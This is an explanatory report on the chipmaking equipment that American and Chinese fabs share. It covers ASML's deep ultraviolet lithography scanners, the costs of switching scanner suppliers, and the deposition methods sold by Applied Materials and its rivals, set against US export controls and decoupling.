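# The chipmaking equipment that American and Chinese chipmakers share: ASML lithography, Applied Materials deposition tools and the limits of decoupling

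## What machines does a chip factory need, and who makes them?

Semiconductor manufacturing equipment turns blank silicon discs into computer chips. A chip factory, or fab, needs hundreds of these machines, and the most expensive cost well over $100 million each. Five companies (three American, one Dutch, one Japanese) sell most of this equipment, and for decades they have sold it to fabs in both the United States and China. Since 2019 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments have barred them from part of the Chinese market, and many American legislators want further restrictions.

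### The production cycle

A fab makes many chips side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon that is usually 300 mm across. It builds the chips up in layers. *Nanomodular Electronics* (2023) describes the process as a mix of additive steps, which lay down material, and subtractive steps, which remove some of it in a chosen pattern. The fab repeats the same few operations for nearly every layer.

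Before a wafer receives a layer of wiring, a deposition machine covers it with a thin insulating film, often by letting gases react at the wafer's surface. A second machine spins a liquid called photoresist over the film and bakes it. Photoresist changes chemically where light strikes it. A lithography scanner then shines ultraviolet light through a mask, a glass plate that carries the pattern for this layer, and prints the pattern on one patch of the wafer after another. According to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), a square on the mask prints as a rounded square, or as a circle at finer dimensions, which does little harm as long as the connections stay intact.

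A developing fluid washes away the resist that the light has altered (or, with some resists, the part it hasn't), leaving a stencil. An etching machine removes the film where the stencil leaves it bare, usually with electrically charged gas. Cleaning machines strip off the leftover resist and debris. Inspection machines then detect defects and measure overlay, which is how accurately the new pattern lines up with the layer below. For wiring, the fab fills the etched trenches with copper and polishes the surface flat. The wafer then goes back for its next film.

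In a working fab the loop is less regular. *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis with data from a plant in Reutlingen, Germany, found that the number of steps varied widely between products. The number also grew when a batch of wafers failed a test or waited too long between machines, because the plant then had to redo some of the work.

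Each mask carries one pattern, so the number of masks is a simple measure of how often the cycle repeats. *Mask count*, an old entry in the online chip encyclopedia WikiChip, gives more than 20 masks for a complete chip and sometimes more than 30, which is a rough guide to older processes. For the 7 nm process of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, WikiChip gives about 87. The next generation, 5 nm, would have needed about 115 masks with the same kind of scanner, but TSMC cut the number to about 81 by printing the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can draw in one exposure what older light needs several to draw. A wafer at an advanced node therefore goes through the cycle roughly three times as often as one at an old node. Because each cycle contains several operations, the wafer may go through a thousand or more of them over two to three months.

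Small errors add up because the process repeats so many times. Suppose each round ruined one chip in a hundred, independently of the other rounds. After 30 rounds about 74% of the chips would still work, and after 87 rounds only about 42%. If the loss were one in a thousand, 87 rounds would leave about 92%. The share of working chips, called the yield, heavily affects a fab's costs, so a chipmaker cares as much about how consistently a machine performs over months of use as about the finest pattern it can produce.

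### Node names and kinds of chip

A node is a generation of chip technology, named in nanometres (billionths of a metre), such as 28 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once roughly matched a length on the transistor, the tiny electrical switch that chips contain in their billions, but it no longer matches any measurable feature. WikiChip explains the present names by a rule of thumb. To fit twice as many transistors into the same area, a chipmaker has to shrink the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates and the spacing between neighbouring wires to about 0.7 of their former size, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half. Each new node's name is therefore about 0.7 times the last, even when the actual dimensions have not shrunk by that much.

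If node names were measurements, going from 16 nm to 7 nm would multiply the number of transistors in a given area by (16/7)², or about 5.2, but TSMC claims a threefold gain in logic density. Node names are still a fair way to rank one company's processes, though a poor way to compare two companies. Nodes of 28 nm and older are commonly called "mature", and under American export rules logic chips count as "advanced" from the 16 nm and 14 nm generation onward. Mature nodes are not obsolete. In December 2026 the Hindustan Times called 28 nm chips the workhorses of consumer electronics and cars, and reported that China makes about two-thirds of them.

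Strictly, the nanometre names apply to logic chips, the processors that do the calculating in phones, laptops and servers. Two kinds of memory chip also matter. DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a computer's working memory. It stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. The charge leaks, so the chip has to renew it many times a second and loses its data when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its charge without power, so phones and solid-state drives use it for storage.

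The machines a chipmaker needs most depend on how it makes its chips denser. Makers of logic and DRAM have long relied chiefly on printing finer patterns, so lithography matters most to them. NAND makers stack memory cells, now in more than 200 layers, by depositing film upon film and etching narrow, very deep holes through the whole stack, so they depend more on deposition and etching than on lithography. Large AI processors need both advanced logic and high-bandwidth memory, which consists of DRAM chips stacked and wired together beside the processor.

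### The toolmakers

No company makes every machine in the cycle, and each of the five largest has a stronghold.

ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography scanners. It also makes most of the deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which nearly all fabs use. Nikon and Canon of Japan sell DUV scanners too, but far fewer of the more advanced ones.

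Applied Materials, of Santa Clara, California, has the widest product range of the five. Its core business is deposition, but it also sells machines that polish wafers, etch them and implant ions (charged atoms that change how silicon conducts electricity).

Lam Research, also Californian, specialises in etching and some kinds of deposition, which makes it especially important to NAND makers. Tokyo Electron of Japan dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist and develop it after printing, and it competes with Lam and Applied in etching and deposition. KLA, the third Californian company, makes the instruments that inspect and measure wafers between steps.

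China has its own toolmakers, including Naura and AMEC, which make etching and deposition machines, and Piotech, which mainly makes deposition machines. They are growing. 张 (2026), in *半导体设备企业三季报*, a survey of quarterly results for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put Naura's revenue for January to September 2026 at 31.5 billion yuan, about 15% more than a year earlier. None of them yet sells a scanner that matches ASML's.

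### The fabs on each side

American chipmakers have little in common apart from their machines. Intel designs and makes its own processors, with its main American fabs in Oregon and Arizona. Micron, based in Idaho, makes NAND and is the only large American maker of DRAM. It took 20.6% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea, according to TrendForce figures in UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Texas Instruments makes analogue chips, which manage power and convert signals, at nodes that are decades old. GlobalFoundries makes chips to other companies' designs and stopped developing a 7 nm process in 2018.

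TSMC's plant in Phoenix, Arizona, brought the most advanced foreign process technology to the United States. In December 2022, TSMC planned to spend $40 billion on two phases, one for chips of the 5 nm family and one for the 3 nm family (Patel and Ahmad, 2022). By March 2025, it had expanded the project to $165 billion.

China's largest chipmaker is SMIC, of Shanghai, which makes chips to order, as TSMC does. Hua Hong, also of Shanghai, does the same at mature nodes. CXMT, of Hefei, makes DRAM, and YMTC, of Wuhan, makes NAND. Counterpoint Research estimates that YMTC ranked third in the world by volume in the third quarter of 2026, with 16% of the NAND capacity shipped. The estimate is taken from UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, which cites the Korea Herald.

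Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, designs China's best-known artificial intelligence processors, the Ascend series, but depends on other companies to manufacture them. Its main supplier is SMIC, and the Hindustan Times reports that SMIC pushes its DUV machines to their limit to produce chips such as the Ascend 950.

### Where the machines go

SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association, put worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment at $135.1 billion in 2025, up 15% from 2024. The table's annual figures by region come from SEAJ (2026), the association of Japanese toolmakers that compiles the data with SEMI. Its figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from *한국 반도체 장비 매출 1년 새 54% 급증* (박, 2026), a report for a Korean news site. The last figure for "rest of world" is the total minus the other regions.

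| Equipment billings, US$ billion | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 49.55 | 49.31 | 11.91 |
| Taiwan | 16.56 | 31.50 | 10.89 |
| South Korea | 20.47 | 25.75 | 9.08 |
| North America | 13.69 | 10.89 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 7.83 | 9.52 | 2.44 |
| Europe | 4.85 | 2.86 | 1.23 |
| Rest of world | 4.19 | 5.23 | 1.48 |
| Total | 117.14 | 135.06 | 40.53 |

China is the largest single market for chipmaking equipment and bought about four and a half times as much as North America in 2025. Its share of the total fell from 42% in 2024 to 37% in 2025 and 29% in the second quarter of 2026. Chinese spending has held roughly level, while Taiwan and South Korea have spent heavily on capacity for artificial intelligence chips and the memory used with them.

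The boom has since accelerated. On 3 December 2026 SEMI reported worldwide equipment billings of $48.84 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than a year earlier and the third record in a row. Billings for the first nine months of 2026 come to about $126 billion, including $36.55 billion in the first quarter. SEMI's July forecast of $165.9 billion for the whole year, reported in EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026), now looks low, because fourth-quarter billings would have to fall by almost a fifth from the third quarter to match it.

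The regional figures count machines by where they go, whoever owns the fab, so they are an imperfect comparison of American and Chinese chipmakers. Samsung and SK Hynix both run large memory fabs in China, and their purchases there count as Chinese. Micron, an American company, makes most of its memory in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore, so much of its spending is counted outside North America. North America's $10.89 billion therefore understates how much American chipmakers spend with the five toolmakers. The totals also include machines for testing and packaging finished chips, and sales of these grew much faster than sales of wafer equipment in 2025.

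### Shared dependency and decoupling

American and Chinese chipmakers share a dependency when they need the same kind of machine, buy it from the same few companies, and could not soon get an equivalent elsewhere. Cleaning equipment doesn't meet this test, because although fabs everywhere buy it, a buyer who loses one supplier can usually find another. American legislators have been working on a similar test for the MATCH Act, a bill that would press allied countries to restrict more sales to China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version of the bill put forward in April, would require officials to list "key chokepoint" equipment. In doing so, they would have to settle how to tell whether China, or another "country of concern", already makes a given machine in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's.

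A lithography scanner or deposition machine stays in use for decades and needs spare parts, software and visits from the maker's engineers for as long as it runs. A fab that stops buying foreign machines therefore still depends on the companies that made the ones it has.

Artificial intelligence made this commercial arrangement a matter of military policy, because the most capable AI systems need many advanced chips to train and run, and both governments expect such systems to matter in war. The House amendment would have Congress declare that applications like artificial intelligence "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power", and that China should not use American or allied technology to make the chips they run on.

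Decoupling means separating the American and Chinese supply chains so that neither depends on the other or on suppliers that both use. A ban on new sales would not be nearly enough, because the machines already in Chinese fabs would still need foreign parts and service. China could also have to do most of the adjusting. If Chinese fabs replaced every machine from ASML, Applied Materials and the rest with a Chinese one, American fabs could keep buying from the same five companies. But American fabs could still lose something, because the toolmakers' sales in China help pay for research on the next generation of machines.

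## Why do American and Chinese chipmakers both depend on ASML's deep ultraviolet scanners?

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners print most of the layers in nearly every chip. ASML makes about nine in ten of the most capable ones, and few other companies can supply them. American fabs that own extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use them only for the finest layers, so they still need DUV for others. Chinese fabs can't buy EUV machines and print every layer with DUV or longer wavelengths.

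### How a scanner prints a pattern

The light comes from a laser whose gas sets the wavelength, which is 248 nm for krypton fluoride (KrF) and 193 nm for argon fluoride (ArF). An illuminator shapes the beam and sends it through the mask, or reticle. Below the mask, a column of lenses shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the photoresist. The features on the mask can therefore be four times as large as those on the wafer, and small errors in the mask shrink by the same factor.

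According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, the optics in its highest-resolution DUV machines are more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne. The German company Zeiss has supplied ASML's optics since the late 1980s. The laser pulses warm the lenses, and a temperature change of a few thousandths of a degree can distort the image enough to spoil chips. Actuators shift individual lenses to correct for this while the scanner runs.

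The lens can't cover a whole wafer, so the scanner prints one field at a time, an area of at most 26 by 33 mm. To expose a field, it projects a narrow slit of light and moves the mask and the wafer through it together, the mask four times as fast as the wafer. The stage that carries the wafer then moves to the next field, and the scan begins again. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 82 fields. ASML's fastest immersion model processes 330 wafers an hour, which leaves about 11 seconds for each wafer. To reach such speeds, ASML builds its scanners with two wafer stages, so that the machine can measure the surface of one wafer while it exposes another.

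### The limit on resolution

One formula sets the finest pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a dense row of equal lines and gaps, so the half-pitch is the width of one line. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect. The remaining factor, k1, covers everything else in the process that affects resolution, such as how light strikes the mask. ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

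The limit arises because closely spaced lines on the mask split light into several beams, and finer lines send the beams further apart. If the pitch on the wafer is p, the directions of two neighbouring beams differ by wavelength/p, measured in the sine of the angle (for light in air). The lens must collect at least two beams to recreate the lines, since a single beam would light the wafer evenly. A lens with numerical aperture NA accepts directions from −NA to +NA, so two beams fit only if wavelength/p is no more than 2NA. The smallest possible pitch is therefore wavelength/(2NA), and the smallest half-pitch is a quarter of wavelength/NA.

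ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1470* describes the company's most productive dry ArF scanner, which has a numerical aperture of up to 0.93. "Dry" means that there is air between the lens and the wafer. The scanner's resolution limit is 0.25 × 193 nm / 0.93, or about 52 nm.

Dry lenses had little room left to improve. A lens's numerical aperture is the sine of the widest angle it accepts, which can't exceed 1, multiplied by the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer. Air's index is almost exactly 1, but water's is about 1.44 at this wavelength, so immersion scanners keep a thin layer of purified water under the lens to raise the aperture above 1. The press release *ASML Introduces the Industry's Highest NA Immersion Tool for Volume Chip Production* (2005) announced the XT:1700i, which raised the aperture from 0.93 to 1.2 for chips at the 45 nm node. Later models reached 1.35, where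 ASML has stayed since. The resolution limit is now 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nm.

Fabs stop slightly above 36 nm, the limit at a k1 of 0.25. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives production limits of 38 nm for lines that all run in one direction and 40 nm for patterns that run in two, or k1 values of about 0.27 and 0.28. At 0.25, the two beams would pass through the very edges of the lens, on opposite sides. Real beams have some width, so part of the light would miss the lens, and the contrast between line and gap would collapse. Fabs also need some tolerance for uneven wafers and small errors in the light dose.

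A half-pitch of 38 nm means one line every 76 nm. The tightest wires in TSMC's 28 nm process are about 90 nm apart, so a single immersion exposure can print them. In its 7 nm process they are about 40 nm apart, and a fab without EUV has to make them by multi-patterning, which uses several exposures or repeated deposition and etching.

### Overlay and throughput

All of ASML's current immersion scanners use the same wavelength of light and the same numerical aperture, so the newest model does not print finer lines than one ASML launched in 2015. Chipmakers pay for the newest model because it places each layer more accurately and works faster.

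Overlay error is the misalignment between one layer of a chip and the layer below. If a metal contact lands a few nanometres to one side of the wire it should touch, the connection may fail or short-circuit to a neighbouring wire. For the NXT:1980Di, ASML promises an overlay error of 1.6 nm or less when the same machine prints both layers, and 2.5 nm or less when two machines of the same type print them. Fabs care a great deal about the second figure because a wafer that has to return to one particular scanner must often wait.

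The error on a finished wafer is larger than the scanner's own, because etching, heating and warping also move the pattern. AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV* (2018) reported that a 7 nm process could tolerate a total error of 3.5 nm, and that ASML allowed the scanner 2.5 nm. For 5 nm, the figures were 2.4 nm and 1.9 nm. If the sources of error are independent, their squares add up, so everything other than the scanner could contribute about 2.4 nm at 7 nm but only about 1.5 nm at 5 nm. A fab that buys a better scanner to move to 5 nm must therefore improve the rest of its process as well. The NXT:1980D met the 7 nm requirement, while 5 nm required the NXT:2000i or an EUV machine.

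A scanner's throughput is the number of wafers it exposes in an hour or a day. Raaijmakers, who covered ASML for the Dutch magazine Bits&Chips, wrote in 2021 that throughput had risen from 175 wafers an hour on the 2010 NXT:1950i to 275 on the NXT:2000i, while overlay error had fallen by more than half.

Faster scanners let a fab buy fewer machines. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month, each with the 87 exposures of TSMC's 7 nm process, needs roughly 3.5 million exposures a month. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, the latest machines have run at more than 6,000 wafers a day, and at that rate 20 scanners would be enough. At 4,000 a day the fab would need 29. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimate in *The Lithography Loophole* that 90 immersion scanners cost $5–7 billion, or about $55–80 million each. The nine extra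 machines would then cost $500–700 million, before the floor space and staff to run them. This overstates the cost, since cheaper dry scanners make many of the 87 exposures, but a slow scanner is still a poor bargain even at a steep discount.

### ASML's range, from 248 nm to immersion

ASML sells DUV scanners in four broad groups. The table's figures for immersion machines come mainly from *DUV 產品和商業機會* (Boom, 2024), a presentation to investors by the head of ASML's DUV business. Those for dry machines come from the same presentation and from ASML's product pages, including *TWINSCAN XT:860N* and *TWINSCAN NXT:870B*. The table gives matched-machine overlay, except for dry 193 nm, where ASML gives the error on the finished wafer.

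| Group and typical models | Finest line in one exposure | Overlay | Wafers per hour | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 248 nm: XT:860N, NXT:870B | 110 nm | 6–7.5 nm | 260–400 | Finest layers at nodes of about 130 and 110 nm; coarse layers at every later node |
| Dry 193 nm: XT:1460K, NXT:1470 | about 65 nm | under 4.5 nm | over 300 (NXT:1470) | Finest layers at 90 and 65 nm; medium layers at later nodes |
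| Immersion: NXT:1970i, NXT:1980i | 38 nm | 2.5 nm (1980i) | up to 330 (1980i) | Finest layers from 45 nm down to 7 nm; medium layers at newer nodes |
| Immersion: NXT:2000i, 2050i, 2100i, 2150i | 38 nm | 2.0 nm, falling to 1.0 nm | 275–310 | Finest DUV layers at 7 nm and below, alongside EUV; advanced DRAM |

ASML also makes scanners that use 365 nm light, called i-line, whose wavelength is too long to count as deep ultraviolet. They print the coarsest layers and the wiring in chip packages.

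Each group of scanners took over the finest layers from the group before it, which kept printing the rest. A modern chip still contains many layers with wide shapes and loose tolerances, such as the openings through which a fab implants ions into the silicon. Printing these on an immersion scanner would waste an expensive machine, so a 5 nm fab also needs a large fleet of 248 nm scanners.

The NXT:1980i is the hardest scanner to classify because chipmakers can use it for both mature and advanced chips. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi*, customers use the newest version at both advanced and mature nodes to print "mid-critical" layers, those just above the most sensitive transistor layers. Evertiq's *China ‘dissatisfied’ with Dutch controls on ASML chipmaking tools* describes the 1970i and 1980i as machines for 7 nm-class chips, and the Dutch government has required a licence to export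 them since 2024. A scanner that prints a 28 nm layer in one exposure can print a 7 nm layer in several, if its overlay is good enough.

An installed machine's model name also doesn't reliably indicate its performance. When ASML launched the NXT:1980Di in 2015, it told customers it could upgrade any NXT:1970Ci in their fabs to the same level, EEJournal reported. ASML still sells such upgrades, which improve overlay and speed on machines that fabs have run for years.

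### How many layers still use DUV

As a rule of thumb, a 28 nm process uses 40 to 50 masks, depending on the customer's options, and DUV and i-line scanners print all of them. TSMC's 7 nm process uses about 87 masks, which is consistent with Fedasiuk and Torres's figure of more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm logic chip. TSMC's first 7 nm generation had no EUV layers, and a later version, N7+, had up to four.

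*Business model and capital allocation strategy* (Dassen, 2024), a presentation by ASML's chief financial officer, put the average number of EUV exposures in advanced logic chips at 19 to 21 for 2025. Even with 21 EUV exposures, a wafer in TSMC's 5 nm process would still need longer wavelengths for about 60 of its roughly 81 layers, or about three-quarters.

TSMC planned more than 20 EUV layers for its 3 nm process, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. TrendForce, citing the Korean outlet TheElec, reports 20 for Samsung's 3 nm process and a number in the high twenties for its 2 nm process. But Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* refers to only a "handful" of EUV layers at 3 nm, and ASML's own introduction to its DUV machines mentions one or two in a given chip. These lower numbers conflict with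 ASML's figures for investors and probably reflect older processes. Even with the higher EUV counts, DUV prints most of the layers, though by a smaller margin.

Memory production relies less on EUV. Dassen put the 2025 average for DRAM at five EUV exposures, and NAND makers don't use EUV in production. Boom expected worldwide wafer exposures at all wavelengths to rise from 525 million in 2024 to more than 900 million in 2030, with growth in every DUV category. ASML has an interest in such a forecast, but the forecast fits the layer counts.

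EUV has also raised the requirements for some DUV machines. In a chip that uses both, an immersion scanner must often print a layer directly above one from an EUV machine, even though the immersion scanner uses lenses and the EUV machine uses mirrors. Raaijmakers reported that logic makers preparing for 3 nm had asked ASML for closer matching between the two. ASML responded with the NXT:2050i, which aligns its layers with those from ASML's EUV machines to within 2.5 nm on the finished wafer, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. An American fab that buys EUV machines therefore has another reason to buy its best DUV machines from ASML.

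### American and Chinese fabs at the same node

GlobalFoundries makes 14 nm chips in Malta, New York, and SMIC has made them in Shanghai since 2019. The tightest wires in the GlobalFoundries process are about 64 nm apart, less than the 76 nm that a single immersion exposure can print, so chips of this class need two exposures on an immersion scanner for some layers. Neither company uses EUV in production. They don't publish lists of their scanners, but double exposure requires such precise alignment that they probably use ASML machines of the NXT:1970i and 1980i class or better.

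Chinese and American chipmakers have both made 7 nm-class chips without EUV machines. SMIC produced and sold 7 nm chips this way in 2022, and Intel makes chips of similar density on a process called Intel 7, in Arizona among other places. GlobalFoundries had also planned to start 7 nm production with DUV alone before it abandoned the node over its cost, according to Wikipedia's *7 nm process*. A DUV-only process at 7 nm was thus a normal commercial choice for a time, though American commentators often treat SMIC's as an improvisation forced by export controls, and Fedasiuk and Torres call the Chinese use of DUV machines a "loophole".

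Intel then used EUV for some layers of its next process, Intel 4, and kept DUV for the rest. SMIC has had to push DUV further and use it for every layer. Both companies still need immersion DUV scanners, but SMIC needs more scanner time per wafer than a rival with EUV and has no alternative if ASML stops selling to it.

### Nikon, Canon and the rest of the market

Dassen presented ASML's financial model for 2030, which assumes that the company will have all of the EUV market, 90% of the immersion market and 65% of the market for dry scanners. Fedasiuk and Torres also put its present share of immersion shipments at 90%, and Boom credited it with 92% of the immersion capacity that chipmakers had added since 2012. The shipment and capacity figures nearly agree, which suggests that the 90% share is more than an optimistic assumption by ASML.

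ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to Sterling's July 2026 Reuters report, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*. If that was 90% of the market, other companies shipped about 15 in total. In practice, the other supplier has been Nikon, because Canon doesn't make immersion scanners. Sterling attributes ASML's position to two decades of steady improvement in yield and throughput, which pushed both Japanese companies aside. Nikon kept some important customers for a long time, including Intel, which bought immersion scanners from both Nikon and ASML.

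Canon and Nikon compete more seriously with ASML in dry scanners, where Dassen's 65% figure for ASML's share leaves them about a third of the market. Canon sells 248 nm and i-line machines, and Nikon sells both types as well as dry 193 nm machines. According to Nikon's *NSR-S220D Deep UV*, its 248 nm scanner handles up to 250 wafers an hour, close to the 260 that ASML's XT:860N handles but far below the newer NXT:870B's 400. A fab that lost access to ASML could probably equip its coarser layers with Japanese scanners, with some loss of speed, but it could not replace its immersion scanners the same way. Nikon would have to increase its output several times to replace even a modest share of ASML's immersion scanners, and Japan also restricts exports of immersion equipment to China.

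### Why a fab can't easily change supplier

Even if another company offers a scanner with the same resolution, a fab with a working process also has to align the new scanner's layers with those its existing scanners print. Every lens distorts the image slightly in its own pattern, so when different scanners print successive layers, the difference between their distortions becomes overlay error. ASML measures these patterns and adjusts its machines to match one another, including machines of different wavelengths, but another company's scanner starts outside this system. Nikon's figures for its 248 nm machine give some idea of how much mixing scanners can add to the error. Overlay is 2.5 nm at best, but 5 nm in "mix-and-match" use, where different scanners print the layers. The extra 2.5 nm hardly matters for a coarse layer, but at the 7 nm node it would use up most of the tolerance.

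Masks add to the expense of switching scanner makers. All scanner makers use masks of the same outer size and a fourfold reduction, so a mask from an ASML line would physically fit in a Nikon machine. But engineers distort the shapes on the mask to compensate for the way their corners round off in printing, and they calculate these corrections for a particular lens and illuminator setting. For critical layers, a fab that changed to another maker's scanner would have to check the corrections and often order new masks. ASML advertises that its newer immersion machines accept masks its customers already own, which makes it easier to stay with ASML.

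The fab must then requalify each product. Its engineers have to find new settings for focus and dose, print test wafers, measure them and compare the yield with the old yield. Buyers such as carmakers usually insist on approving a change like this before they accept the chips. The burden is heaviest for mature fabs, which need less accuracy from their scanners but have far more products to requalify. According to Boom, a typical advanced fab makes about 40 products, while a typical mature one makes about 1,500. If each of those 1,500 products used only 30 masks, the fab would own 45,000 masks.

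Even a new model from the same supplier takes time to become reliable. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* reports that the machine reached its reliability target in a record two months, compared with six for the previous generation.

The need for service also makes it harder for chipmakers to switch from ASML to another supplier. Immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, Fedasiuk and Torres write, and ASML's own engineers often do it on site. ASML expected service and upgrades to bring in about €6.2 billion in 2024, more than a fifth of its sales. A fab that mixed two makers' scanners would have to keep two stocks of spare parts and train its technicians on both.

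Most of these costs fall on existing production lines. A chipmaker that builds a new fab for new products has no old masks to replace and no installed scanners to match, although it still has to develop a process on the unfamiliar machine. New fabs are therefore a new supplier's best opening. Even there, Sterling notes, a chipmaker that chose a less capable scanner would normally accept lower productivity and a higher cost per chip.

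## Why do both depend on Applied Materials' deposition tools?

Applied Materials sells machines for more kinds of film than any of its rivals, and both American and Chinese fabs have built production lines around them. China still provided a quarter of the company's revenue in its latest quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Applied Materials forecasts quarterly revenue above estimates on strong AI chip demand* (2026). But chipmakers depend less on Applied than on ASML, because several other companies sell machines that can deposit most of the same films. How hard Applied is to replace depends on the film and on whether a fab already makes it on an Applied machine.

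Deposition takes about 24% of chipmakers' spending on wafer-processing machines, or roughly $29 billion in 2025, according to ASM International's *Annual Report 2025*. ASM International is a Dutch rival of Applied Materials and a separate company from ASML.

### Inside a CVD chamber

Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) turns gas into a solid film on the wafer. A robot arm lays the wafer on a heated plate in a sealed chamber, and pumps draw out the air. Gas then flows in, usually through a plate with many small holes that spread it evenly. The gas contains a precursor, a compound that carries the atoms the film needs, and often a carrier gas that dilutes the precursor and helps carry it to the wafer.

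ASM International divides what follows into four stages. The gas stream carries the precursor to the wafer, and some of its molecules stick to the surface. There they react, and the atoms that will form the film move about until they bond. The by-products then detach, and the gas stream sweeps them out towards the pump. If the precursor is silane (SiH4), for example, heat splits it on the surface into silicon, which stays, and hydrogen, which leaves:

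SiH4 → Si + 2H2

All four stages go on at once across the whole wafer, and the film thickens until the machine shuts off the gas.

The slowest stage of deposition determines how fast the film grows. At moderate temperatures that stage is the surface reaction, so the film grows evenly as long as the wafer is equally hot everywhere. At high temperatures the reaction uses up precursor as fast as it arrives, so the film grows thicker wherever more gas reaches the surface. Silane at 600–650 °C and about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure deposits 10–20 nm of silicon a minute, so a 100 nm film takes five to ten minutes.

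Fabs deposit tungsten by reacting tungsten hexafluoride with hydrogen, which also produces hydrogen fluoride, a corrosive gas (WF6 + 3H2 → W + 6HF). The gas can damage the layers underneath if it lingers, so fabs usually cover them first with a thin barrier, often titanium nitride.

Films also grow on the chamber walls, where they eventually flake and drop particles onto wafers. The machine must therefore clean itself regularly with reactive gas, and technicians replace worn parts. A chamber's condition changes slightly with every wafer, and much of a toolmaker's skill is in keeping the film consistent despite these changes.

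### Other ways to grow a film

Low-pressure CVD relies on heat and a thin gas. At low pressure, molecules travel further between collisions, so they spread easily into the narrow gaps between stacked wafers and react less with one another before they land. A vertical furnace can therefore coat a large batch of wafers at a time, which makes up for the film's slow growth. The heat, often 600 °C or more, would ruin copper wiring, so fabs mostly use these furnaces early in the process, before they add any metal.

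Plasma-enhanced CVD (PECVD) replaces much of the heat with electricity. A radio-frequency field strips electrons from a small part of the gas, typically about one molecule in 10,000, and the fast electrons break up precursor molecules that would otherwise need a much hotter surface. Making silicon dioxide from TEOS, a common silicon compound, takes 650–750 °C with heat alone, while Applied Materials offers PECVD processes for specialised chips at 180–350 °C. Chipmakers use PECVD for most of the insulating films they add after the first copper layer.

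Flowable CVD fills deep, narrow gaps that ordinary CVD can leave hollow. Ordinary CVD tends to build up fastest at the mouth of such a gap, which can close before the bottom fills. A flowable film behaves like a liquid when it first forms, so it runs to the bottom and fills the gap upwards. The fab then cures the film into a solid, which shrinks it and can leave it weaker than a film made at high temperature.

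Atomic layer deposition (ALD) splits the CVD reaction into two separate steps. One precursor gas enters the chamber and attaches to the surface until no free sites remain, and inert gas flushes out the excess. A second gas then enters and reacts with the attached layer, and inert gas flushes the chamber again. Each cycle stops once the surface is full, so the film's thickness depends on the number of cycles and hardly at all on how much gas reaches a given spot. A cycle typically adds about a tenth of a nanometre, so a 2 nm film takes about 20 cycles.

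ASM International compares CVD and ALD using the deep holes in NAND flash chips. One CVD film leaves the lower part of the hole partly bare, and a second, made with adjusted settings, reaches the bottom but has poor properties there. The ALD film is even and of good quality throughout. ASM sells mainly ALD machines and chose the example, but the physics supports it, because the ALD reaction stops by itself, which gives the gas time to reach the bottom. ASM offers an ALD process to fill trenches up to 100 times as deep as they are wide.

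Epitaxy is a form of CVD in which the new film continues the crystal beneath it. The surface must be very clean and hot enough for arriving atoms to settle into the crystal's pattern. Small temperature differences across the wafer change the film's thickness and composition.

Physical vapour deposition (PVD) is usually done by sputtering, in which charged argon atoms strike a block of solid metal and knock atoms loose, and these land on the wafer. It needs no precursor gas. PVD makes pure, dense metal films quickly and without much heat. But the atoms travel in roughly straight lines, so they coat flat surfaces well and the walls of deep holes poorly.

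### Which chips need which films

The table matches the main films to these methods. The nodes are approximate, because companies adopted each film at different times.

| Film and its job | Usual method | Where chipmakers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Insulator between wires | PECVD | Nearly all chips; low-k versions in logic from about 130 nm |
| Gap fill between transistors | CVD; flowable CVD or ALD in the narrowest gaps | Nearly all chips; flowable films from about 20 nm |
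| Hard mask, a tough stencil for deep or fine etching | Mostly PECVD | Critical layers of logic and DRAM; the deep holes in NAND |
| Strained source and drain | Epitaxy | Logic from about 90 nm |
| High-k gate insulator | ALD | Logic from 45 nm or 28 nm; now also fast DRAM |
| Tungsten contacts and lines | CVD, sometimes ALD | Nearly all chips; the horizontal lines in NAND |
| Metal barrier and copper seed | PVD, with CVD or ALD films added at newer nodes | Logic with copper wiring, from about 130 nm |
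| Alternating layers of the NAND stack | PECVD | NAND with stacked cells |

A low-k film is an insulator that stores less electric charge than ordinary silicon dioxide. Two neighbouring wires act like a capacitor, which a signal has to charge before the voltage changes. Closer wires store more charge, so shrinking a chip would slow its signals if the insulator stayed the same. Low-k films offset part of this slowdown, but they are often porous and fragile, and later etching and polishing can damage them.

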